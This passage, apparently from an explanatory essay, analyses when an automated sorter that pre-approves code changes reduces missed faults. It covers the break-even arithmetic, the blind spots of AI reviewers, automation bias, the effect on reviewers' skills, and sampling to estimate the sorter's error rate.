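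| Faulty changes the sorter approves | Faults the reviewer misses | Total missed each day |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Sorting reduces missed faults only if the sorter approves less than a certain share of the faulty changes:

highest tolerable share = 1 − (detection rate before ÷ detection rate after)

In this example the limit is 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or one third. A sorter that approved half the changes at random would approve half of the faulty ones, so it would make things worse. If reviewers don't use the extra time to read more carefully, the detection rate stays the same and the limit is zero. The team would still save time, but every faulty change the sorter approved would raise the expected number of missed faults.

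Yang's results suggest which changes people should review. AI reviewers did worse on large changes, mixed changes and bug fixes, all of which a sorter can identify in advance. Detection also depended heavily on whether the fault was visible in the diff, but a sorter can't use this because the fault hasn't been found yet. The timeout change consists of two one-line edits with a single purpose, so a sorter that relied on size and variety would probably approve it. A rule requiring a person to review every edit to a shared setting would catch this change, and a text search is enough to apply it.

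An AI reviewer could check whatever the sorter approves, but the two may make the same mistake. If both judge the timeout mainly from its diff, both will probably consider it safe. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose a review process in which several specialized agents do much of the checking and people still make the key decisions. They list automation bias among the unsolved problems and have not tested the process. A person who approves changes because an agent labeled them "low risk" makes the decision only formally, since they are relying on the agent's judgment of the risk.

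Sorting also affects what reviewers learn. *3100 Opinions* argues that shallower review slows the growth of reviewers' skills, which makes later reviews worse. A newcomer who sees only the most difficult changes misses the simple ones that would have taught them how the system works, such as which programs share a setting.

A team could estimate its own sorter's error rate with the same kind of random sample that would test Meta's system, if the sampled changes go into the ordinary queue without a label. The sample has to be fairly large. If one of the 40 approved changes is faulty each day, and reviewers check four of the 40 and catch 60% of the faults in those four, they will find a fault about once every 17 working days. Ten such finds would take about eight months to collect and would still give only a rough estimate.
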